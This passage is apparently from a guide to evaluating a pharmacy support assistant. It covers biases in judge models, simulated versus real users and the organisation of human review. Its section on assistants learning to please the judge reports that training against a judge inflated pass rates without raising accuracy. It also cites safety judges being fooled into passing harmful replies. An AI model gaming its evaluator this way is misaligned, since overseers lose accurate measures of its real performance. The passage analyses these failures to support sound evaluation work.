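2. Show each pair in both orders and measure the preference for a position.
3. Repeat the test at least three times, with stored replies switched off so that each run is new.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one about preference and one about correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that the preference for a position is within 10 percentage points of even before calling the judge reliable.

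All five habits are good, but a team could follow them without ever testing the judge on its own conversations. The changes in rank are the best reason to run that test too. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning to keep them comparable, so the figures may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

### Checks that need no human verdicts

The pharmacy can run some tests before the pharmacists have graded anything. The simplest is to run the judge twice on the same items. In a small check by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict both times on 71 of 82 items, so 13% of its verdicts changed with nothing else changed. Before the pharmacy credits an update with lowering its measured failure rate from 6% to 5%, it should know how much that rate varies between runs without an update.

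DeShong and colleagues built a longer screening procedure that looks for faults in the raw scores, compares cheap judges with expensive ones, tests for favouritism and checks whether the choice between two models depends on the judge. It found several faults that averages would have hidden. Gemma-4-31B-it left out 1.6% of its marks, and running it again left the same gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every reply full marks for following instructions in four of six sets. In 35 replies, one of the small models trailed off into repeated or invented text until it hit the length limit, yet Granite-4.2-30B gave these replies the same average mark for correctness, 0.94, as it gave the others. The pharmacy could run a similar test by pasting nonsense or a tenfold dose into good replies. A judge is unsuitable if it doesn't mark these replies down. Even if it does, its marks still need to be compared with the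 pharmacists' judgements, because all the judges could share a mistake.

Changing the wording of the prompt slightly is another useful test. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave it a mathematical form. Examination boards use item response theory to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In this version a reply takes the place of the candidate, and each wording of the judge's prompt takes the place of a question. The probability that a reply receives at least mark *k* is

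P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the reply's underlying quality, which stays the same across wordings. β_k is the quality at which the judge gives mark *k* or higher half the time, and α is how sharply a wording separates good replies from bad ones. Choi and colleagues introduced typing errors, line breaks and synonyms, and measured how widely quality varied among replies with the same mark. They called a judge consistent if this spread changed by less than about 10% between wordings. None of their seven judges, all fairly old by now, was consistent on every criterion.

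More detailed instructions often made marks more consistent. For GPT-4o's marks on whether a dialogue sounded natural, the variation fell from 28% to 10%, and to 1% when the model also reasoned step by step. GPT-4o-mini's marks on the same criterion became less consistent, so a team can't assume that a longer prompt will reduce variation.

Choi and colleagues also estimated what share of the variation in quality was real rather than measurement error. They took a share below 0.7 as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects, I think correctly, that the share depends on the replies as well as the judge. If all the replies are about equally good, there is little real variation, and even an excellent judge gets a low share.

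Zhu shows the same problem in classical test theory, the older statistics of exam reliability. KR-20, one of its measures, shows how consistently the items on a checklist rank the replies. It was 0.522 for Claude Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no errors would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were. Anyone who reports such a figure should also report its value for known correct verdicts. A team can measure its judge's consistency without human verdicts, but it needs them to check whether the judge is right.

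### Order, length and family

When a judge compares two answers, for instance from the old and new versions of an assistant, a preference for the first or second position can affect its verdict. In *Reliability without Validity*, this preference ranged from 0.2 percentage points away from an even split, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 19 for Qwen 3 8B. Awuni and colleagues tested four older families of openly available models, which chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Random indecision can't explain a rate that high, because if a judge picks answer A with probability *q* in each order independently, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which never exceeds 50%.

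The usual remedy is to run the judge with the answers in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, though this also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. The pharmacy's pass-or-fail judge sees one conversation at a time, so answer order can't affect it. It might still favour whichever verdict the prompt lists first, which is why Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled the options.

Length seems to affect judges' verdicts less than it used to. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, far smaller than the effects that studies reported in 2023. But this result comes from one prompt and one way of measuring. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical experiment from the same year in which long answers still received high marks after the researchers had paired them with unrelated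 questions. A team can easily test for this by adding a few true but irrelevant sentences to some replies and checking whether any verdicts change.

Judges may also favour answers from their own model or its relatives. Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. All eight models tended to rank their own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places. Giving the models a list of criteria did not remove the effect. Revealing the names reduced it by only 0.09 places, so hiding names does little to prevent it. In simulated consultations the effect was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

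Testing whether a judge favours its own model family requires comparing different judges on the same answers, as Ansari and colleagues did. The more obvious method, checking whether a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to other answers, doesn't separate bias from quality, because Qwen's answers may be better. When Awuni and colleagues used that method, Qwen seemed to favour itself by 16 percentage points and Yi, another model family, not at all, but the scores closely followed the quality of the families' answers (r = 0.95). When they compared judges on the same answers, Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families showed such a difference, between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because the judges could predict their own family's text more easily, and accounting for this shrank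 the effect by 61%.

Other studies have found different results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three did neither. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for a judge's own family, and *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern. DeShong and colleagues didn't detect a bias either. The studies use different models, tasks and statistics, so it is hard to say why their results differ. A team shouldn't assume that its judge is biased, or in which direction.

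The pharmacy can measure favouritism by having two judges, one from the assistant's model family and one from another, grade replies from both families that pharmacists have already graded. If the related judge misses more of the assistant's failures than the unrelated judge does, but catches the other model's failures just as well, favouritism is a likely cause.

### Why a panel helps less than expected

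Taking a majority vote of several judges can reduce such errors. Suppose each of three judges misses 30% of wrong doses. If they err independently, the vote misses 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%. If they all miss the same cases, the vote still misses 30%, and the pharmacy pays for three judges but catches no more wrong doses than it would with one.

Rao and Callison-Burch found something close to the second situation, even among judges that work very differently. They compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 verdicts with human labels. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. On criteria with graded marks, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

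On the 84 graded verdicts where Jev was wrong and most confident, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors were independent, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, even allowing for how often each judge gives that particular wrong mark elsewhere. On Decider's most confident errors, the models repeated the wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies behaved similarly, and no panel was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

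Some of these apparent errors may not be errors. Among items graded by several people, the graders disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes. Even if the judges are right and the labels are wrong, a panel adds little, because its members agree anyway.

Combining judges saved money. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. In most of the test sets, a decision model that graded the easy cases and passed the doubtful ones to a language model could match the best language model's accuracy for less than half the cost. The choice of judges and how they are weighted also matter. In *CAREBench*, a panel of three reached a kappa of 0.55 with human graders when the researchers weighted its members, and 0.50 when they counted equally.

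Before paying for a second judge, the pharmacy can test it on the failures that the first one missed. The judge described earlier caught 70 of 100 missing warnings. A second judge with the same recall and independent errors would catch about 21 of the remaining 30. If it catches only three, the money is better spent on a pharmacist or on evidence that neither judge was given, such as the customer's list of medicines.

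### When the assistant learns to please the judge

A judge's error rates apply only to the judge and the assistant that the team tested. Companies sometimes update hosted models without changing their names, so a team should record the exact version and rerun the test set regularly. A new assistant can make the error rates just as unreliable, because it may make mistakes that the judge wasn't tested on. This risk is greatest when developers have used the judge to train the new assistant.

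Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this with school mathematics problems. A small Qwen model wrote answers and judged them without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to produce more answers like those it had accepted, and tracked accuracy with an automatic comparison to the true answers that was not used in training. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The pass rate did not become inflated when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so the reward caused the inflation, not the training method.

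The size of the gap follows from the definition of a pass rate:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − accuracy, so the danger is greatest on tasks that the assistant often gets wrong. To keep the model's accuracy low, Zhou had prevented it from reasoning. With reasoning, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was only 0.09. On a set of factual questions where accuracy was 89%, the pass rate was not inflated. Training a Gemma model in the same way inflated the pass rate in three of five attempts.

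Training made the wrong answers convincing to other judges too. Afterwards, Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of them, and a panel that required all three to agree still accepted 55%. If the three judges had erred independently at those rates, they would all have accepted 47%, so most of the panel's failure came from each judge accepting so many wrong answers, and only about 8 points came from a tendency to accept the same ones.

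The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recalculate the answer and reject when unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one under review. The pharmacy can do the same by having the judge of wrong doses state the highest dose and shortest interval that the leaflet allows for this customer before it assesses the reply. The method needs a judge that can solve the task itself, and in a programming test the weakest judge did worse with it. It also needs an answer that a program can match, so it is better suited to checking doses than to judging whether a reply is sympathetic.

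A team can cause the same problem without training anything. Zhou had a model write 16 solutions to each programming problem and kept the one that the judge rated highest. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the real one grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of working programs rose only from 27% to 29%. Repeatedly rewriting an assistant's instructions to raise the judge's pass rate is a milder form of this selection. The pharmacy should therefore keep some conversations for its pharmacists to grade and never use those verdicts to choose between versions. If the judge's pass rate rises and the pharmacists' doesn't, the assistant has probably become better only at passing the judge's checks.

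### The case against judge models

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted judge models before establishing that these models measure what they are supposed to. They also challenge four assumptions behind the enthusiasm for judge models.

The first assumption is that a judge can stand in for a person. The usual evidence is that its marks correlate with human marks, but human grading has long suffered from vague instructions and undefined criteria. The second assumption is that models are capable evaluators. Their explanations sound plausible, but studies seldom check whether they reflect how the model reached its verdict. In one study that the paper cites, small changes to harmful replies led safety judges to rate as many as 100% of them as safe.

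The third assumption is that judges let evaluation grow without limit. But related models now write the training data, grade the results and receive the grades, which can inflate scores, an effect Zhou later measured. The fourth is that judges are cheap. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that they usually cost less than people, but point to the energy they use and the income that human graders lose. They compare judge models to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks that researchers once welcomed for the same reasons but that later had problems with data quality.

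The first two objections matter most to a team choosing an evaluator. The obvious reply is that human verdicts have the same faults, so those faults can't be a reason to prefer people. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) adds that studies of judge reliability treat sets of human labels as the truth and never audit them. Chehbouni and colleagues agree about the human faults but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if human verdicts are unsound, matching them doesn't show that a judge is measuring anything.

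Both sides are right, and which point matters more depends on the failure. When two pharmacists disagree about a dose, they can check the leaflet, so the pharmacy can correct its human verdicts and then test the judge against them. They have no similar reference for deciding whether a reply was disrespectful. On such questions, models tend to agree with one another more than people do, and a judge's consistent verdicts may hide real disagreement among customers.

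## Running simulated users and comparing them with real ones

For four of the pharmacy's six failures, some of the conversations the judge model grades would come from simulated users. If those users don't behave like real customers, even accurate grades can misrepresent how the assistant performs with real customers.

### Writing the customer's part

A simulated user starts as a written brief. For the customer whose hay-fever tablets arrived crushed, it might read:

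> You are a customer of an online pharmacy, writing to its support assistant. Your hay-fever tablets arrived crushed, and you want a refund, not a replacement. Your order number is 4471 and your date of birth is 3 May 1980. Give each of these facts only when the assistant asks for it. If it asks for anything else, say you don't know. You are short-tempered and write brief messages. Stop once the assistant has confirmed or refused the refund, or after ten messages.

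The list of facts gives the model less reason to invent details, and the temperament affects how it phrases things.

Studies use different rules for ending simulated conversations. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, made their simulated users continue for four turns, then let them end the conversation, and cut them off after ten. Negi, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, kept a list of the driver's requests and marked each one as completed, incomplete or dropped. A conversation ended early only if no requests were outstanding and at least half the permitted turns had passed.

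Most language models are trained as assistants, and they tend to revert to that role when simulating users. Liu and colleagues found that GPT models stayed in character better when the chat history labelled the simulator's own messages "assistant" and the chatbot's messages "user". Gemma 3 began every message with "Okay", so they removed the word automatically. Small changes to the simulator's instructions can also help. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), the simulated customer broke the rules on 4 of 50 tasks, for example by giving several approvals at once. After the researchers specified the order of the customer's actions and when to hand back control, it broke the rules on none.

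### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

Suppose the developer leaves the date of birth and the instruction about unknown facts out of the brief. The simulated customer gives the order number, and the assistant asks for a date of birth to confirm the customer's identity. The simulator makes one up. It doesn't match the customer's record, so the assistant correctly refuses the refund and suggests phoning the pharmacy. The program then looks for a refund in the payments database, finds none and records a failure. If the developer responds by loosening the identity check, the assistant gets a better score but becomes easier to defraud.

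Reviewers can catch such errors by reading the customer's side of the conversation. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, two people reviewed each conversation. They checked whether every customer message followed the simulator's general rules and the task's instructions, used any tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally. They separated errors that made the task impossible from harmless ones. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) used a similar procedure and found errors that could make even a correct agent fail, such as invented identity details, in 4 of 194 conversations. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers rejected 4 of 312 simulated replies.

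These figures are reassuring about unfair failures, but a simulator's mistakes can also help the assistant. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the simulated user. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had failed a check of its own behaviour. When simulated users strayed from their goal, which happened 134 times, the agent's success rate fell by about 52 percentage points. The most common error, giving information too early, happened 480 times but changed the success rate by only about 4 points, too little to notice from the scores alone.

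If the simulated customer opens with the order number, the date of birth and the reason for the refund, the pharmacy can't find out whether the assistant would have asked for the date of birth. An assistant that never checks identity would pass the test. A program can catch much of this by comparing every number and date in the simulator's messages with the brief, and by recording whether the assistant had asked for each fact before it appeared. The team can then exclude the faulty conversations from the assistant's results and rerun them.

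### Real people on the same tasks

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still not behave like a real customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test of this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in the 165 airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, with three people attempting each task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The assistant was always GPT-5.2, and the same program checked every outcome.

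The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The simulated customers were easier to serve. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's. In one task, returning an air purifier, the person replied to a request for a name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns.

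Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of realism into a score out of 100. Four cover behaviour, one compares success rates, and one compares the ratings that people and models gave the assistant. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's models, more capable models were not reliably more realistic as customers, so a team shouldn't assume that the newest model will be the most realistic.

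Simulated users were also poor at rating conversations the way real users do. After each conversation, people and models completed the same survey. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant higher than people did, by about 55% of the length of the scale for how human it seemed and by 18% for overall performance. The pharmacy therefore has to survey real customers to find out whether they are satisfied.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used fewer tasks but a wider range of people, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the assistant. It had attempted each of τ-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and the researchers chose three tasks at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. Each participant then attempted four of these 18 tasks. To compare people with simulated users, Seshadri and colleagues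 calculated

calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |success with people at level *i* − success with simulated users at level *i*|

where *wᵢ* is the share of the human conversations at that level. Because the formula ignores the direction of each difference, an overestimate on easy tasks can't cancel an underestimate on hard ones.

For participants in the United States, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. Simulation underestimated the assistant on the hardest tasks, where the assistant had never succeeded with a simulated customer but succeeded with 30.8% of people. It overestimated the assistant on moderate tasks, where the success rate was 60% in simulation but 39.0% with people.

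Some of the underestimate probably comes from how the researchers picked the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if all five attempts had failed. Some of those failures were presumably bad luck, so further attempts would have gone better with any kind of customer. When the researchers reran the simulation with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. The way tasks were picked less easily explains the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level has only three tasks.

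The two studies therefore differ on how much simulation overstates an assistant's success rate. Zhou and colleagues found that it usually does, by up to 14 points. In *Lost in Simulation*, the average success rate was 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans, a much smaller gap, and its direction depended on the task. The assistants, tasks and participants all differed between the studies, so it's hard to identify the reason. Zhou and colleagues also used a model to discard conversations in which people had played their part badly. That probably raised the human success rate, so the gap might have been larger with less careful customers. A team can't correct its own score by subtracting the gap found in either study.

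The choice of simulator can also change the score. With GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 shop tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The range in *UserProxyBench* was wider, from 64.4% to 79.6%. But *BizAgentBench* found only small differences between simulators, and in *AppWorld-UL* the standard deviation was 2.2 points. The size of the effect evidently depends on the test, so a team that changes its simulator should rerun the old version of its assistant with the new simulator before comparing scores.

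### Customers whom the simulator represents badly

An average can also hide large differences between groups of customers. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most of the groups below. The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Assistant's success rate | Calibration error |
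|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, AAVE, 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the assistant succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of AAVE. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Since dialect and race coincided in this sample, the study can't separate their effects. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

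A typical error was taking the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the right item for the wrong model. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. The ordinary simulation gave a single score for everyone, so it could not have revealed this gap.

Telling the simulator to play someone from a particular group did not reliably help. Giving it a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, reduced the calibration error for India by 7.9 points, but doing the same for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points, and for Nigeria it made little difference. Asking the simulator to be less polite brought the results closer to those of AAVE speakers and further from those of Standard American English speakers. If the pharmacy serves many older customers, or many who write in a second language, it should recruit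 some of them.

Real customers also make more mistakes than simulated ones. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the customer for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users, and the assistant alone for 24% and 49% respectively. Failures blamed on the customer still matter to a developer, because real customers will keep misreading questions and forgetting order numbers, and an assistant that can't recover from these mistakes will fail them.

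### When customers have to understand the answer

The randomised study by Bean and colleagues gives stronger reason for caution. Simulated patients did better than real participants at naming a relevant condition and at choosing the right course of action. They chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases, while real participants did so in fewer than 44.2%.

The simulated patients also did not reliably show which scenarios people would find difficult. They chose a course of action ten times for each of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, and in 26 combinations they were right every time or wrong every time. Real people's decisions varied far more. The simulated patients' scores for naming conditions had no relationship with people's scores, and their scores for choosing a course of action had only a weak one. Each additional 10 points of simulated success went with only about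 2 to 3 more points of human success, and for two of the three chatbots the margin of error included zero.

The conversations suggest two reasons. In 16 of the 30 the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out information the chatbot needed. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. For the pharmacy, this means that a correct warning in the transcript doesn't guarantee that the customer understood it, and testing with simulated customers is a poor way to check whether real ones do.

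### Leaving and arguing

In both τ-bench studies, the human participants were also acting. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, objects that someone told to want a refund can't decide the refund isn't worth the trouble. Chen instead used 2,790 real conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's sales agent and its customers, 793 of which ended in a payment. At chosen points, a model read the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model classified both the real and simulated messages on a scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

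On average, the simulated messages were only 0.09 too high for people who eventually bought, but 0.40 too high for those who did not. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages and considered the purchase in 21.9%, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5% and considered it in 40.1%. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient reduced the average error but made simulated buyers too reluctant, so the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Refund requests differ from sales conversations, but the pharmacy's simulated customers will probably still sit through a tedious identity check that real ones would abandon.

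Simulated users may also object at the wrong times. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated users' next messages at points in real ChatGPT conversations where the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Users simulated by GPT-6 Luna objected after 27.1% of each.

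Luna mainly objected when the chatbot was wrong. When the chatbot endorsed a mistaken opinion, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, even though it was playing the person who held that opinion. Real users objected 12.2% of the time. If the pharmacy's simulated customer believed that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant agreed, a simulator like Luna might well correct the assistant, which would then apologise and give the right answer. A real customer would probably accept the wrong answer and look for antibiotics.

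Models labelled the messages and decided which opinions were mistaken, so the exact rates are uncertain. Behaviour also varied between simulators. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted to being challenged roughly as real users did, although they objected too often overall. A team should test the simulator it plans to use.

### Measuring and improving realism

Liu and colleagues' method for this is called realsim. They collected about 1,000 real conversations across 16 subjects, from travel planning to mental health, summarised what each user was trying to do, and gave that task to a simulated user. They then compared the real and simulated conversations as groups on eight features: length, intentions, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, language and errors. Comparing groups matters because each simulated conversation may look plausible on its own even when hardly any of the simulated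 users get annoyed.

Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as a human user, and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot more. The detailed personas made some mismatches with real users worse, including the one in personal details. The pharmacy could repeat the comparison with a few hundred of its own conversations and a handful of simple measures, such as message length, how often customers complain, and when they first mention the order number.

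In *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), Google researchers tested whether simulated users react to bad service. They collected more than 4,000 conversations about buying clothes, with people randomly assigned a helpful or a deliberately unhelpful assistant. A simulator that had only written instructions stayed polite and patient with the unhelpful assistant. Two others had learned only from real conversations with the helpful assistant, one through examples in its prompt and one through further training. Both showed more frustration with the unhelpful assistant. A separate program could still recognise nearly all the simulated conversations as simulated. The pharmacy can run a simpler version by making its assistant misread every order number and checking whether the simulated customers get annoyed.

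Real examples correct only some of the differences between simulated users and people. Huang found that they brought Luna's overall rate of objections closer to that of people but did not make it more sensitive to being challenged. Prompts meant to make a simulated user more realistic can make it less so. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection when they asked models to include misunderstandings and interruptions in simulated meetings (*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, 2026).

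A lower score for the assistant doesn't prove that the simulated customer is more realistic. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest to real users on most of Liu and colleagues' measures, though part of their data came from the same collection UserLM was trained on. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants do worse with UserLM and attributes this to weaknesses that more cooperative simulators hide. But Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM followed a customer's brief poorly and sometimes even introduced itself as a customer-service agent.

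In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), most of an assistant's apparent weakness with simulated users came from the simulator's own mistakes. On τ²-Bench, the assistant succeeded in 61% of conversations with people and 22% with the simulator UserLM. A model identified the causes of failed conversations, and a researcher checked its work. The model attributed 21% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 75% of those with UserLM. When the researchers excluded failures caused by the user or the test environment, the success rates were 75% with people and 70% with UserLM.

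### Steering the simulator towards failures

Realism matters less when the aim is to find failures. Negi and colleagues deliberately made their simulated drivers difficult. The simulator had five strategies, including changing the subject and returning to it, adding conditions one at a time, and planning several stops with little time. A judge model graded every reply, and once a strategy had produced the intended failure, the simulator dropped it and tried others. Negi and colleagues tested an in-car assistant prototype with six language models and compared these guided conversations with ordinary simulated ones.

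The judge marked 82.7% of the guided conversations as failures, compared with 19.2% of the ordinary ones. On average, a guided conversation revealed 2.96 times as many types of failure as an ordinary one, and guidance produced 2.2 times as many distinct failing conversations in the same testing time. The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but this comparison covered only 37 conversations. Some of the gain may come from the guided test's more varied drivers and slightly longer conversations.

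It is less clear whether guidance found new kinds of failure. When the researchers grouped similar failing conversations, the ordinary simulation covered 99.0% of the groups and the guided one 96.9%. Guidance mostly made rare failures common. For example, poor planning appeared in 0.6% of ordinary conversations (about 34) and 62.3% of guided ones (about 1,800). The higher rate helps a team trying to understand and repair the failure, and is even more valuable to a team that can run only 50 conversations.

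The pharmacy could write its own strategies for the simulator, such as having a customer mention warfarin early and ask about back pain ten messages later, or having a distressed customer only hint at their distress. A person should confirm a sample of the failures, since a customer who is awkward enough can make a reasonable answer look bad. The 82.7% comes from a simulator searching for failures, so drivers should not be expected to meet them at that rate.

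### Which results a team can use

The evidence supports using simulated users to find failures. If the assistant promises a simulated customer a refund and doesn't issue it, that is a real fault, provided the simulator followed its instructions. Finding no failures is weaker evidence that the assistant works, because simulated customers may never create the confusion that causes a failure.

Simulated users also work for regression tests, which check whether a new version has broken something that used to work. The team should use the same simulator and briefs for both versions and run each task several times. In *Lost in Simulation*, the standard deviation between runs was 3.5 points with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, so two single runs of an unchanged assistant could easily differ by 5 points.

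Simulated users can probably rank assistants when the differences are large, but there is less direct evidence for this. Neither τ-bench study had people try a range of assistants, so neither could check whether simulated and real customers would rank them the same way. A ranking is most likely to be wrong when versions differ in how they handle something simulators rarely do. If one version asks for a missing order number and another guesses, a test in which simulated customers always supply the number won't show the difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare assistants first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the order holds.

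Simulated users can't currently provide a trustworthy estimate of how often an assistant fails real customers. The error varies with the simulator, the task and the customer. Running more simulated conversations doesn't remove it, because that only gives a more precise failure rate for simulated users. To tell the pharmacy's manager what share of refund requests go wrong, evaluators have to check real requests.

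## Organising human review

Some of that checking needs people, such as pharmacists to look for missing warnings. Suppose the pharmacy has people grade 200 real conversations about medicines. The measured failure rate will depend partly on the assistant and partly on how the pharmacy organises the grading.

### Who reads

Lay raters are cheaper and easier to recruit than experts, but they may prefer different answers to specialist questions. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in their own field, and ten lay raters per field compared the same pairs. A judge model, GPT-4, agreed with the lay raters 80% of the time in both fields, but with the dietitians 64% of the time and the psychologists 60%. Telling GPT-4 to act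 as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 percentage points, equivalent to one of the 25 questions.

The judge often missed harmful or inaccurate advice that the experts noticed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 is an old model and the test was small, but the pattern is a concern for anyone who uses lay raters to check a judge. If lay raters and a judge model both approve the friendly ibuprofen reply, their agreement shows only that they rate the same things highly.

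The researchers paid lay raters about $12 an hour and gave each expert a $75 gift card for the whole survey. A company would probably have to pay more. The pharmacy can save its pharmacists' time by having lay raters grade rudeness. Only customers know whether they understood an answer, but their satisfaction is poor evidence that the advice was right.

### What each reader sees

Reviewers can check a dose faster if they see only the message that contains it. They need the whole conversation to spot missing warnings, because the customer may have mentioned warfarin much earlier. Reviewers who check marked claims one by one can also miss that a reply is misleading as a whole. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context, in ways that subtly lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

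A good compromise is to show readers the whole conversation and have them mark the passage that justifies a "fail". For a missing warning, they would mark the customer's mention of warfarin and the reply that ignored it. Marking takes a little longer, but when two readers disagree, the pharmacy can see whether they were looking at the same passage.

Readers also need to look things up. A pharmacist who grades from memory will catch the well-known drug interactions but may miss an obscure one, or mark a dose as wrong when the leaflet now allows it. Requiring the reader to check the leaflet could easily double the time per conversation, so the pharmacy might require it only when a reply mentions a dose, a medicine or a condition.

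Experts can overlook some kinds of error until someone prompts them, even in material they know well. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), three scientists assessed a model's answers to questions about their own papers. From 68 questions and answers, the team listed 20 error patterns in seven categories, including invented technical terms and fabricated citations. Ten other scientists then tried the list on answers about their own papers. They noticed errors of correctness and completeness without prompting, and the list appeared to help them find others, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations.

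This was an interview study, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. But a list is easy to try. The pharmacy's version might cover the customer's age, other medicines, pregnancy and the maximum daily dose. Pharmacists should probably read freely first and use the list afterwards, so that it doesn't narrow what they look for.

The study also shows why experts should help write the list. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service, but left out the main early test. A model developer noted only that the answer lacked detail and crucial information, which could apply to almost any short answer. A scientist identified the missing test and noted that most of the lessons for improving the array had come from it, which would help someone repair the AI system.

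### Whether readers see the judge's verdict

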